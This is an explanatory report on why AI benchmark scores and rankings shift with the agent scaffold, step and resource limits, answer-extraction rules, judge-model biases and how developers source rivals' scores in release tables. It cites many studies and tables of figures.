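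Liu and Han did find exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the 445 tasks. OpenCode does not continue a reply that the output limit cuts off, and 34 attempts ended that way, of which 33 failed. When they raised the limit on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though chance could explain that gain. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks over two runs, but by less than 2 on the larger set.

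The two studies used different tasks as well as different scaffolds. Li and colleagues allowed up to eight hours for each Terminal-Bench task, which gives a scaffold many more chances to cause a run to fail than a typical SWE-bench repair does.

Newer or stronger models do not necessarily depend less on the scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that they would depend less, then tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds were 14 points apart, or 28 when runs affected by a software fault were excluded. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. A scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles beat the basic loop on these harder tasks for Claude models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini. The basic loop also had different web tools, so the planning and reviewing roles may not explain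 the whole gain. Starace ran every model with reasoning switched off, whereas most people use them with it on.

### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the scaffold often affects an agent's score more than the model does. They ran three models in each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and ran each combination twice. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks, the improved one shortened the history and retried failed commands, and the full one added self-checks and could return to an earlier state.

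| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | **65.5%** |
| GPT-5.4 | **55.0%** | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | **59.0%** | 60.5% |

Each model comes first in one scaffold. The variance between scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. But Zhang and colleagues picked these models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, so the variance between models was small from the start. The models' leads of 0.5 to 2.5 points are also too small to trust on 100 tasks. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full scaffold are better evidence that the scaffold affects the score.

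The model can matter more than the scaffold when the models tested vary more widely. Liu and Han cite results from Agents' Last Exam in which scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. So no fixed percentage of an agent's score is due to the model. The model's share appears larger when the tested models differ greatly in ability and the scaffolds are similar, and smaller when the models are nearly equal and the scaffolds are very different.

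This also helps explain why *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds rankings stable overall even when scores shift. It suggests that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one on a hard benchmark, and that scaffolds built around one family of models may be a minority. *Coding Agents Have Converged* seems to support this further, since adding one number for the model and one for the scaffold accounts for 98.9% of the variance in its scores. But the calculation fits 16 numbers to only 20 scores, so it would match them closely even if some models gained more than others.

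The scaffold can affect token use and cost far more than accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds and found that pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per Terminal-Bench task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it also scored lower.

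### Would more tasks make the ranking reliable?

Adding tasks reduces the luck in which tasks a benchmark contains, but it cannot show how the models would do in another scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put this into a formula for the reliability $R$ of a model ranking, where 1 is perfect:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_S}}$$

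The test has $n_T$ tasks and $n_S$ scaffolds. $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between the models' general levels, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ measures how much their relative strengths depend on the task, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ how much they depend on the scaffold, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variation. The scaffold's general effect is missing because it does not change the order. With endless tasks, the formula becomes

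$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MS}^2/n_S}$$

If the two variances are equal, a test's reliability is at most 0.5 with one scaffold and at most 0.8 with four.

Hardy and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Rankings of model and scaffold combinations had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the models themselves had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. Adding any number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Still, a tester with money for more runs may learn more from a second scaffold than from another hundred tasks.

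### Step limits

A step limit has no effect on an agent that stops before reaching it. OSWorld's usual limits are 50 or 100 steps, but in *OS-Symphony* (2026) an agent using GPT-5 with a limit of 100 ended most of its runs within 15 steps, whether it had succeeded or failed. It tended to stop too soon, with high confidence, so a higher limit would have helped little.

Other experiments produced very different curves:

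| Benchmark | Step limits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, long desktop tasks | 150, 300 and 500 | GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks at each limit |
| SceneActBench, work on 3D scenes | 10 to 150 | Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the agent |
| EmbodiedCLBench, tasks with a known shortest path | 0 to 6 more than the shortest path needs | Success rose steadily for all three methods |

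In *SceneActBench* (2026), the ranking of the agents changed as the step limit rose. The gains also depended heavily on the kind of task. Camera tasks gained 51.3 points on average, while the change on tasks with jointed objects ranged from −3.0 to +6.1. The scores for lower limits come from intermediate states of longer runs. An agent that knew it had only ten steps might have worked differently, so those scores may be too low.

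With no spare steps in *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), an agent with examples from earlier attempts in its prompt succeeded on 15% of tasks, and an agent without them succeeded on 0%. The agent with examples also gained more as the step limit rose.

A step limit can penalize a model for sending fewer actions per step, even if it works just as well. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 made an average of 482 tool calls in 103 steps when it could send several at once, but used about 190 steps when it had to send them singly. A 150-step limit would cut off an average run with single calls but not one with grouped calls. At the actual limit of 500, the model completed 20.6% of tasks with grouped calls and 18.5% with single ones, a difference of about two tasks.

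GPT-5.5 always groups its calls in that benchmark, but Claude models do so only if the tester enables it. A tester who leaves the option off and sets a low limit therefore puts Claude at a disadvantage.

The choice between a step limit and a token limit can affect which model scores higher. GPT-5.6 Sol (34.4%) and Claude Fable 5 (33.8%) score almost the same on Terminal-Bench 3.0, but Sol took more steps and Fable used more tokens. A tight step limit would probably hurt Sol more, and a tight token limit would hurt Fable more. Epoch AI limits tokens in its own SWE-bench scaffold, but sets the limit high enough that models reach it only when something has gone wrong, such as a loop. The scaffold also reminds the model of its remaining budget after every step, so the model has a chance to finish before the tokens run out.

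### How memory changes the score

Anthropic's engineers noticed that their results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system reserved exactly that amount for each agent's container and killed the container if it used more, while the leaderboard's provider let containers go over the limit briefly.

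In February 2026, in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, they reported an experiment with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. The post gives figures for three of the settings:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
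| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About +2 points, within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Success hardly rose because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4. The agent could now use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests.

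In one task, bn-fit-modify, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some language models start by installing standard data-science packages. If the container has little memory, it crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other language models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which works with either a low or a high memory limit. A language model's success on this task therefore depends partly on whether its usual approach fits within the memory limit.

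Hardware could plausibly change a ranking this way, but the experiment did not show that it does. Anthropic saw the same trend in several of its own models, though the size of the effect varied, and had not rigorously tested other developers' models. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leads below 3 points on agent leaderboards until they know the setups match. This advice matters most when the two scores come from different laboratories' machines.

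The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows outputs of 128,000 tokens. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

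Any change to the resources now also requires a new major version and new runs, so a score from version 3.0 should not be compared with one from 4.0.

### A simple common scaffold or each developer's own product?

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's product. The lower score is the one to compare with other models' scores in the standard scaffold, where the top six ranged from 41.0% to 45.9%. The higher score is closer to what a Claude Code customer gets, but comparing it with the other models' standard-scaffold scores would credit the model with the work of Anthropic's product team.

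*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, takes the first approach, running every model in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. This measures how well a model works with a few basic tools. Such a scaffold can still favor models that need little help, as PI favored GPT-6 Astra. A common scaffold also changes over time. Epoch AI's is a simple loop with a command line and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Model scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, so the older scores are no longer comparable with newer ones.

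Developers' own products are not always their models' best scaffolds. Li and colleagues compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with the four other scaffolds, with these scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | Claude's best elsewhere | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | GPT's best elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | 68.9 | 65.4 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| ALE-CLI (professional work) | 54.3 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 58.5 |
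| Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 57.1 | 55.6 | 60.3 |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the products, because the best of four scaffolds' scores is more likely to be a lucky one. Even so, Codex ranked fourth, third and second among GPT's five scaffolds, so it has no clear advantage. Claude Code ranked first twice and second once.

Other evidence is mixed on whether models do better in their developers' own scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which commercial models did best in those scaffolds. Liu and Han measured a lead of about 2 points for Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, but it was not statistically significant. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete tasks of about the same length in those products as in METR's own scaffold.

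Some products also choose or adjust the reasoning effort themselves, in ways a tester can neither see nor correct, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page.

Some tables mix the two approaches. Terminal-Bench 3.0 ran GPT models in Codex and Claude models in Claude Code, but it also ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 in Claude Code, where it scored 5.1%. That score measures GLM 5.2 in a competitor's product, and the model might do better elsewhere. Liu and Han found no sign that Claude Code hurt the related GLM-5.3-Flash on SWE-bench Verified, where it passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode. But each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code.

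## Does the choice of marker change which model wins?

After a model has finished a test, the tester's software still has to turn its outputs into a score. Benchmarks mainly use four kinds of marking, and each can reject a right answer:

| Marker | How it works | A right answer it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Searches the output for a set format and compares the answer there with the key | "Concluding he has 5 cars", if the rule looks for "Final answer is 5" |
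| Equivalence checking | Turns the answer and the key into mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equal | "k = 1", if the key says "1" and the checker cannot handle the "k =" |
| Running tests | Runs the model's program and compares the results with the expected ones | A program that lists the right names in a different order from the tests, though the task specified no order |
| Judge model | Asks a second language model whether the answer is right, or which of two answers is better | A correct trivia answer, if the judge tends to reply "incorrect" |

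The first two examples come from Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025). The judge example comes from *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* by Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025). Qwen3-32B's answers to the trivia test TriviaQA scored 3.1% when Qwen3-32B itself marked them, 49.5% when Qwen3-14B did and 93.9% when R1-Llama-8B did. In a sample of 100 answers that people also marked, Qwen3-32B rejected 43 of the 51 that the people accepted. These judges are fairly small open models, and a stronger one should do better at such a simple task.

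### Finding the answer in the text

The rule for extracting answers can change a model's score even when its output stays the same. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, one saved set of 1,319 answers to GSM8K, a school mathematics test, scored 90.4% when the software took the last number in each answer. It scored 87.9% when the software took the number after a fixed marker, and 54.6% under a looser rule that searched for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is". The looser rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

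That experiment used one model, so it says nothing about rankings. Jo and colleagues tried several rules on five open reasoning models. These are some of their GSM8K scores, in per cent:

| How the answer was found | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "flexible" rule in lm-evaluation-harness | 33.3 | 19.3 | 85.1 |
| A rule that looks for phrases such as "the answer is" | 89.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
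| Asking the model again | 95.0 | 91.1 | 91.1 |

R1-Qwen3-8B leads Qwen3-32B by 52 points under the first rule and trails it by 6 under the second. Jo and colleagues propose a third method, in which the model receives the question and its own reasoning, followed by "Answer:", and writes a short reply. This requires another call, and the model may change its answer. But when the researchers read 300 outputs on which the rules and the second call disagreed, taken from another test, the second call matched the model's stated answer far more often than the rules did. They also cite the fact that larger Qwen models outranked smaller ones under the new method, but this is weaker evidence because it assumes the ranking that the test is supposed to find.

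Hugging Face had the same problem on its public leaderboard. Its code for MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult problems, required every answer to end with a particular sentence. In February 2025 it switched to a more flexible checker, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. The average model gained 4.66 points. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, largely because these models usually put the answer in a typeset box that the old code could not read. The top 20 in mathematics changed substantially, although the top four on the overall leaderboard stayed the same.

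Deducting points from a model for ignoring the requested format is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to test whether models follow instructions, but readers will probably take a mathematics score as a measure of mathematical ability.

The marking method also affects the scores of newer models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, checked the marking of ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. On one of them, a small security model scored 0.3% if its output had to match the answer key exactly and 80.0% if it only had to begin with the right answer. On the same benchmark, Qwen3.6 led Gemma-4 by 85.9% to 45.7% when the software scored their written answers, but Gemma-4 led by 86.6% to 59.2% when the software compared the probabilities the models gave to each option.

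Some marking code also drops answers it cannot read. On a task of matching software flaws to their causes, the code could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were right, so the benchmark reported 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%, and a common setup that used a judge model to read the answers gave 70.9%. Under that setup, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. But Berriche and colleagues also changed prompts, sampling settings and output limits, so marking does not account for all of that movement.

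Better extraction does not always change the ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved the way its software read Korean answers and found a correlation of 0.99 between the old and new rankings. The ranking can change when the software misses a larger share of one model's right answers than another's. If model A gets 80% of questions right and the software can read 95% of those answers, A scores 76%. If model B gets 84% right but the software can read only 88% of those answers, B scores 74% and loses.

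### The same models in lighteval and evalchemy

Switching evaluation libraries usually changes the answer-extraction code, among other things. When Hochlehnert and colleagues switched from lighteval to evalchemy with the same hardware, sampling settings and random seeds, S1.1-7B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 22.2% to 17.7%, while the other model's score did not change. Over three runs of 30 problems, S1.1-7B's drop is from about 20 right answers to 16, which may be due to chance.

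Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that libraries also differ in their prompt templates and in the engine that runs the model, so extraction may have had nothing to do with those four answers. To find out, a tester could save one set of outputs and mark it with both libraries' code. The two models kept their order here, but a gap of this size could reverse the order of models with closer scores.

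### Judges that prefer the first answer or the longer one

Benchmarks of open-ended writing, such as essays and advice, rely on judge models. AlpacaEval shows a judge two answers to each of 805 instructions, one from the tested model and one from a fixed version of GPT-4. The score is based on how often the tested model wins. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists the default judges for such benchmarks. For Arena-Hard 2.0, a similar test with harder prompts, the code defaults to GPT-4.1, but the official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5. Two scores on that benchmark may therefore come from different judges.

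A judge may prefer an answer because of where it appears. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four older families of open models, showing each pair of answers in both orders. Switching the order reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs. Choosing at random would reverse it only half the time, so these judges must have favored a position, such as the first answer shown.

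Newer judges are more consistent when the order of the two answers is swapped. In a November 2026 experiment in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five commercial models gave the same verdict in both orders for 78.5% to 89.4% of pairs. But in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), three of 16 judges reversed their verdicts at least 2.4 times as often on a harder test, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed theirs less often.

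The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. This stops a model from gaining by always appearing first. But if a judge always picked the first answer, every comparison would be a tie, and the results wouldn't show which model is better.

Swapping the order of the answers does not remove length bias, because the longer answer is longer in both positions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and several MiniMax releases on four datasets. Stronger judges had less position and length bias, but still had some. Length bias also varies between judges with similar purposes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a preference for longer answers in three judges but not in a fourth, Skywork.

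AlpacaEval has a length-controlled version of its score, and Arena-Hard 2.0 adjusts for both length and Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. In simplified form, such a correction fits this equation to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's strength, $\ell$ is the length of its answer, and $\beta$ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The corrected win rate sets the length difference to zero. Suppose A wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to a total of 0.41 inside the brackets, and its longer answers add 0.50 to that total. Without the length difference, the total is −0.09 and A wins 48% of the time.

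The correction can be too large. A long answer may win because it includes a step that the short one leaves out, and the equation treats that step the same as padding. *OSCAR* (2026) extends the idea by estimating separate effects of position, length and family for each judge. These corrections changed which model came first on a leaderboard.

### Does a judge favor its own family?

A model that often prefers its own answers when judging may be biased, or its answers may be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues criticize the common method of comparing the marks a judge gives itself with those it gives others, because this does not separate bias from quality (*Beyond the Surface*). Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues identify a flaw in earlier experiments and report that correcting it could reduce measurement error by 89.6% (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026).

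Awuni and colleagues control for answer quality by having different judges assess the same answers. If a Llama judge picks Llama's answers more often than other judges do, quality cannot explain the difference. In all four model families, judges picked their own family's answers more often than other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Han and Kim used people's votes as the reference instead. They took 4,000 comparisons from 2025, covering nine models, from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders. In the table, Cohen's kappa measures the judge's agreement with individual votes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kendall's tau compares the judge's ranking of the models with the voters'. The last column shows how much more the judge favored its own provider's models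 than voters did, compared with its treatment of other providers' models.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Own-provider preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | +17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | +13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | −14 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | −4 (may be chance) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | +19 |

Judges don't always favor their own provider's models. Three of the five did, but Haiku marked Anthropic's models down, and GPT-6 Luna favored Anthropic's models over OpenAI's. The votes record what users liked, so a judge that disagrees with them may sometimes be right.

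A judge and a model that don't share a brand can still be related through training data, which a table of model names would not reveal. Developers often train a new model on text that an existing one generated. In *Preference Leakage*, Li et al. (2026) found that judges favor such "student" models when the judge is related to the model that supplied the training text.

Hiding the models' names from the judge does little to reduce its preference for its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that revealing the names reduced this self-preference by about 8%, although one would expect an increase. Removing the marking guide did not weaken the bias. The judge may recognize its own style, so Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced a few words in the answers with synonyms. Self-preference fell, but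 returned when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly.

A forum discussion of an earlier paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, suggests one reason why disguising an answer's style may fail. To mark an answer, a judge in effect has to answer the question itself. Two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a judge is likely to accept a wrong answer from another copy of itself, whatever the style.

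### What happens to the ranking when the judge changes?

The nine models form 36 pairs, and Han and Kim's tau values can be converted into the number of pairs each judge ordered differently from the voters. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reversed two pairs, Opus and Sonnet each reversed six, and Luna reversed 15. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. Running without reasoning may have hurt Luna, but Haiku also ran without it and did well.

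Collecting more verdicts from the same judge helps only if that judge tends to pick the right winner. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs in which voters had a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reproduced that preference for 22 pairs with as few as 25 verdicts per pair. Luna did not reliably reproduce it for 16 pairs, even with the largest samples available, up to 100 verdicts. Checking one judge against another can also miss errors, since Haiku and Flash-Lite got the same pair wrong.

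How closely judges agree also depends on the benchmark. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared model rankings from four judges, one Gemini and three Claude models. The rank correlation (tau) between pairs of judges ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval but from 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard. Only the Gemini judge placed Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. This looks like self-preference, but some of the answers had been cut off, which could have affected the result.

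Other rankings have held up under a new judge. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a test of personalized answers, replacing GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge changed 11 models' scores more than it changed their main ranking. If a judge scores every model lower by the same amount, testers can correct for this by adding a constant. But *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a replacement judge can also change the order of answers, which adding a constant can't fix. It recommends first having the new judge score a fixed set of old answers. If their order has changed, testers need to rescore all the models before comparing them.

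### Do judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

The main defense of judge models is that people disagree about open-ended answers too. Lushtaku and colleagues had ten judge setups mark comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found kappas of 0.08 to 0.17 with the users' votes. When the researchers marked 200 comparisons themselves, in French and English, their own kappa was only 0.2. By that standard, the better judges are nearly as good as a human marker and much cheaper. The defense has some merit, since a low kappa may reflect the difficulty of the task.

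But agreement only counts how many verdicts differ, and a ranking also depends on their direction. Suppose that people compare models A and B 100 times and prefer each 50 times. Two judges each disagree with them on 20 comparisons:

| Judge | Disagreements that help A | Disagreements that help B | Agreement with people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 80% | A 50, B 50 |
| Second | 20 | 0 | 80% | A 70, B 30 |

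If two people also agree 80% of the time, both judges pass the test, yet the second gives A a 40-point lead that people would not. Different people's disagreements may largely cancel out over many votes, but a single judge's bias toward A remains however many comparisons it marks.

In Han and Kim's results, Flash-Lite had the highest agreement with voters of the five judges, but also the strongest preference for its own provider. Its ranking was still close to the voters', perhaps because voters already ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first, so the bias could not move it any higher. The same bias could matter more if a Gemini model were just behind a rival. Testers have to compare the judge with people separately for each model or provider to detect it.

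A judge's good agreement on one test may not carry over to another. In *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the judges by kappa on MT-Bench, a test of conversations, but 19th on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. MiniMax M2.7 ranked 16th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench.

### When a second model plays the customer

In some agent benchmarks, a second model affects the score before marking begins. In Tau-bench, the tested agent plays a customer-service worker and another language model plays the customer. The simulated customer has a goal and reveals details during the conversation, while the agent looks up records and makes changes.

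Suppose a model playing a customer has instructions to exchange a lamp, but only for one of the same color. If the model leaves out the color, the agent may arrange a different exchange and fail, even though it did what the customer asked. A more careful customer model would have given the agent the information it needed. Epoch AI warns that the choice of customer model "can have a sizable impact" on the score, but gives no figure.

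Using the same customer model for every agent removes one difference between the tests, but it may still favor some agents. An agent that asks for every detail at the start could cope with a forgetful customer better than one that waits to be told. That is arguably a real skill, since human customers forget things too. A comparison of two published scores is harder to defend if each developer used a different customer model. The service that runs the customer model can also cause errors. In Epoch AI's tau-bench runs, GLM-4.6 played both agent and customer through the same provider, so a faulty reply on either side could spoil the task.

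## Where do the competitors' numbers in a release table come from?

To get a rival's score for its results table, a developer can copy one from the rival's own publication or a public leaderboard, or run the rival's model itself. A copied score may come from a different evaluation setup than the one the developer used for its own model.

### An audit of 40 technical reports

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) counted how often developers of open-weight models copy comparison scores and how often they rerun the models. The audit started from transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code, which contained 171 language-model architectures on November 13, 2026. The library's documentation links 91 of them to a total of 82 papers. Türkoğlu kept the 64 papers that named the model, dated from 2020 or later and dealt with more than one component, then drew 40 at random, taking about the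 same share from each period.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, separately coded all 40 reports and had to support every answer with an exact quotation and a page number. A script checked that each quotation appeared in the report. When the two models disagreed, a third, xAI's Grok 4.7, decided.

Eight teams had rerun all their comparison models under one setup, and 22 had copied some or all of the comparison scores. Türkoğlu's codes for the individual reports give a fuller breakdown:

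| How the authors got the comparison scores | Reports |
|---|---|
| Reran every comparison model under one setup | 8 |
| Reran some models and copied other scores | 19 |
| Copied scores, with no reported reruns | 3 |
| Did not give enough detail to tell | 10 |

The most common kind of table therefore mixes numbers from different sources, so two neighboring cells may come from different setups. Mistral 7B is one of the eight exceptions. Its developers wrote that they "re-run all benchmarks with our own evaluation pipeline for fair comparison".

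No human has checked the coding. The script can confirm that a sentence exists, but not that the model interpreted it correctly. The two coders disagreed about reruns in six reports and about copying in seven, so either count could be off by a few. Sampling error is a smaller problem because the sample includes 40 of the 64 reports. By the usual formula, between about 12% and 28% of the 64 teams reran everything.

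The results may not describe current releases well, because 28 of the 40 reports date from before 2025 and the oldest are from 2020. Four of the 12 newer teams reran everything, compared with four of the 28 older ones, but these numbers are too small to establish a trend. The sample also leaves out closed models and the 80 architectures without a linked paper, which are the least documented. A table with one copied score counts the same toward the 22 as a table with twenty.

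### Four developers' rules for rivals' scores

Some developers of closed models publish notes on where their comparison scores come from. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, in May 2026, Google DeepMind by default copied rivals' scores from their developers' reports, and it listed the exceptions test by test. It used public leaderboards for tests of office work, finance and tool use. It ran GPT-5.5 itself on CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, and Claude Opus 4.7 on MMMU-Pro, a test with images. On SWE-bench Pro, it ran Gemini in an internal version of its own scaffold, Antigravity, and copied the rivals' self-reported scores, so the models in that row may not have used the same scaffold. Google (2026) used the same default for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in March.

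In February, for its Gemini 3 Deep Think comparison, Google DeepMind ran rival models itself only on tests for which it found no self-reported or leaderboard score, such as the 2025 mathematics and physics olympiads. Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty responses on the mathematics and chemistry olympiads, and requests to GPT-5.2 kept timing out on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, so Google DeepMind left those results out. Counting the failures as wrong answers would have made the rivals look much weaker than they are, but leaving them out gave Gemini fewer competitors on those tests.

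Meta's rule for Muse Spark, in April 2026, was more generous to rivals. According to the *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, Meta ran rival models through their online interfaces and reported either its own result or the developer's self-reported score, whichever was higher. For coding and agent tests, it used the self-reported score and ran the rival model only if there was none. Meta warns that its agent tools and system prompts "may not be specifically tuned" for other companies' models, which may therefore do better with other tools and prompts. This warning matters most for the agent scores Meta measured itself, because there was no self-reported score to replace a result that was too low.

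Meta also describes how a rerun can go wrong on a simple test. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a model has to give the position of a button or other item on a screen, and a correct answer can be marked wrong if its coordinates are misread. Gemini gives the vertical coordinate first, so Meta had to read its answers in that order. Meta suspected that Grok 4.2 was using a different scale from the one requested, and omitted its score.

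Meta extended the rule to leaderboards in September, for Muse Spark 1.3. The developer site Tenten reports that Meta chose the highest comparable score from its own runs, official leaderboards and self-reported results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, states that figures for rival models "generally" come from their developers' published results or from public leaderboards. Anthropic tested some rival models itself. On several biology and chemistry tests, for example, it gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro at least as much network access as Claude.

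OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, from the same week, gives no general rule for where competitors' scores come from. Footnotes explain the Claude scores in some rows, but the page gives no source for competitors' scores on two major coding tests, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

One of those rows has changed since the launch. According to Vellum, which sells software for building AI products, OpenAI's Terminal-Bench row originally listed Claude Fable 5 at 42.0%, Anthropic's own measurement. A later version lists it at 44.5%, the figure on the public leaderboard. Fable 5.1 is still listed at 55.8%, the score from Anthropic's system card, so the row probably now mixes two sources. Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 fell from 13.8 points to 11.3, though neither model changed.

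### Four launches in one week

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the first week of September 2026. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared their tables and found the same rivals' scores reappearing from one announcement to the next. The companies' scores for DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long programming tasks, show the pattern. The figures are in per cent, and Google's come from Vellum's copy of its table:

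| Model | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | – | **75.4** | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | **74.1** |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | **73.7** | – | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 72.7 | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | **67.4** | – | – | 67.4 |

The bold scores are the ones each company published for its new model. Marie points out that they look like a leaderboard but do not come from one controlled experiment. Google and Meta took their competitors' scores from Datacurve's public leaderboard, while Meta ran its own model itself. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) notes that, on September 4, the leaderboard did not yet include Meta's result.

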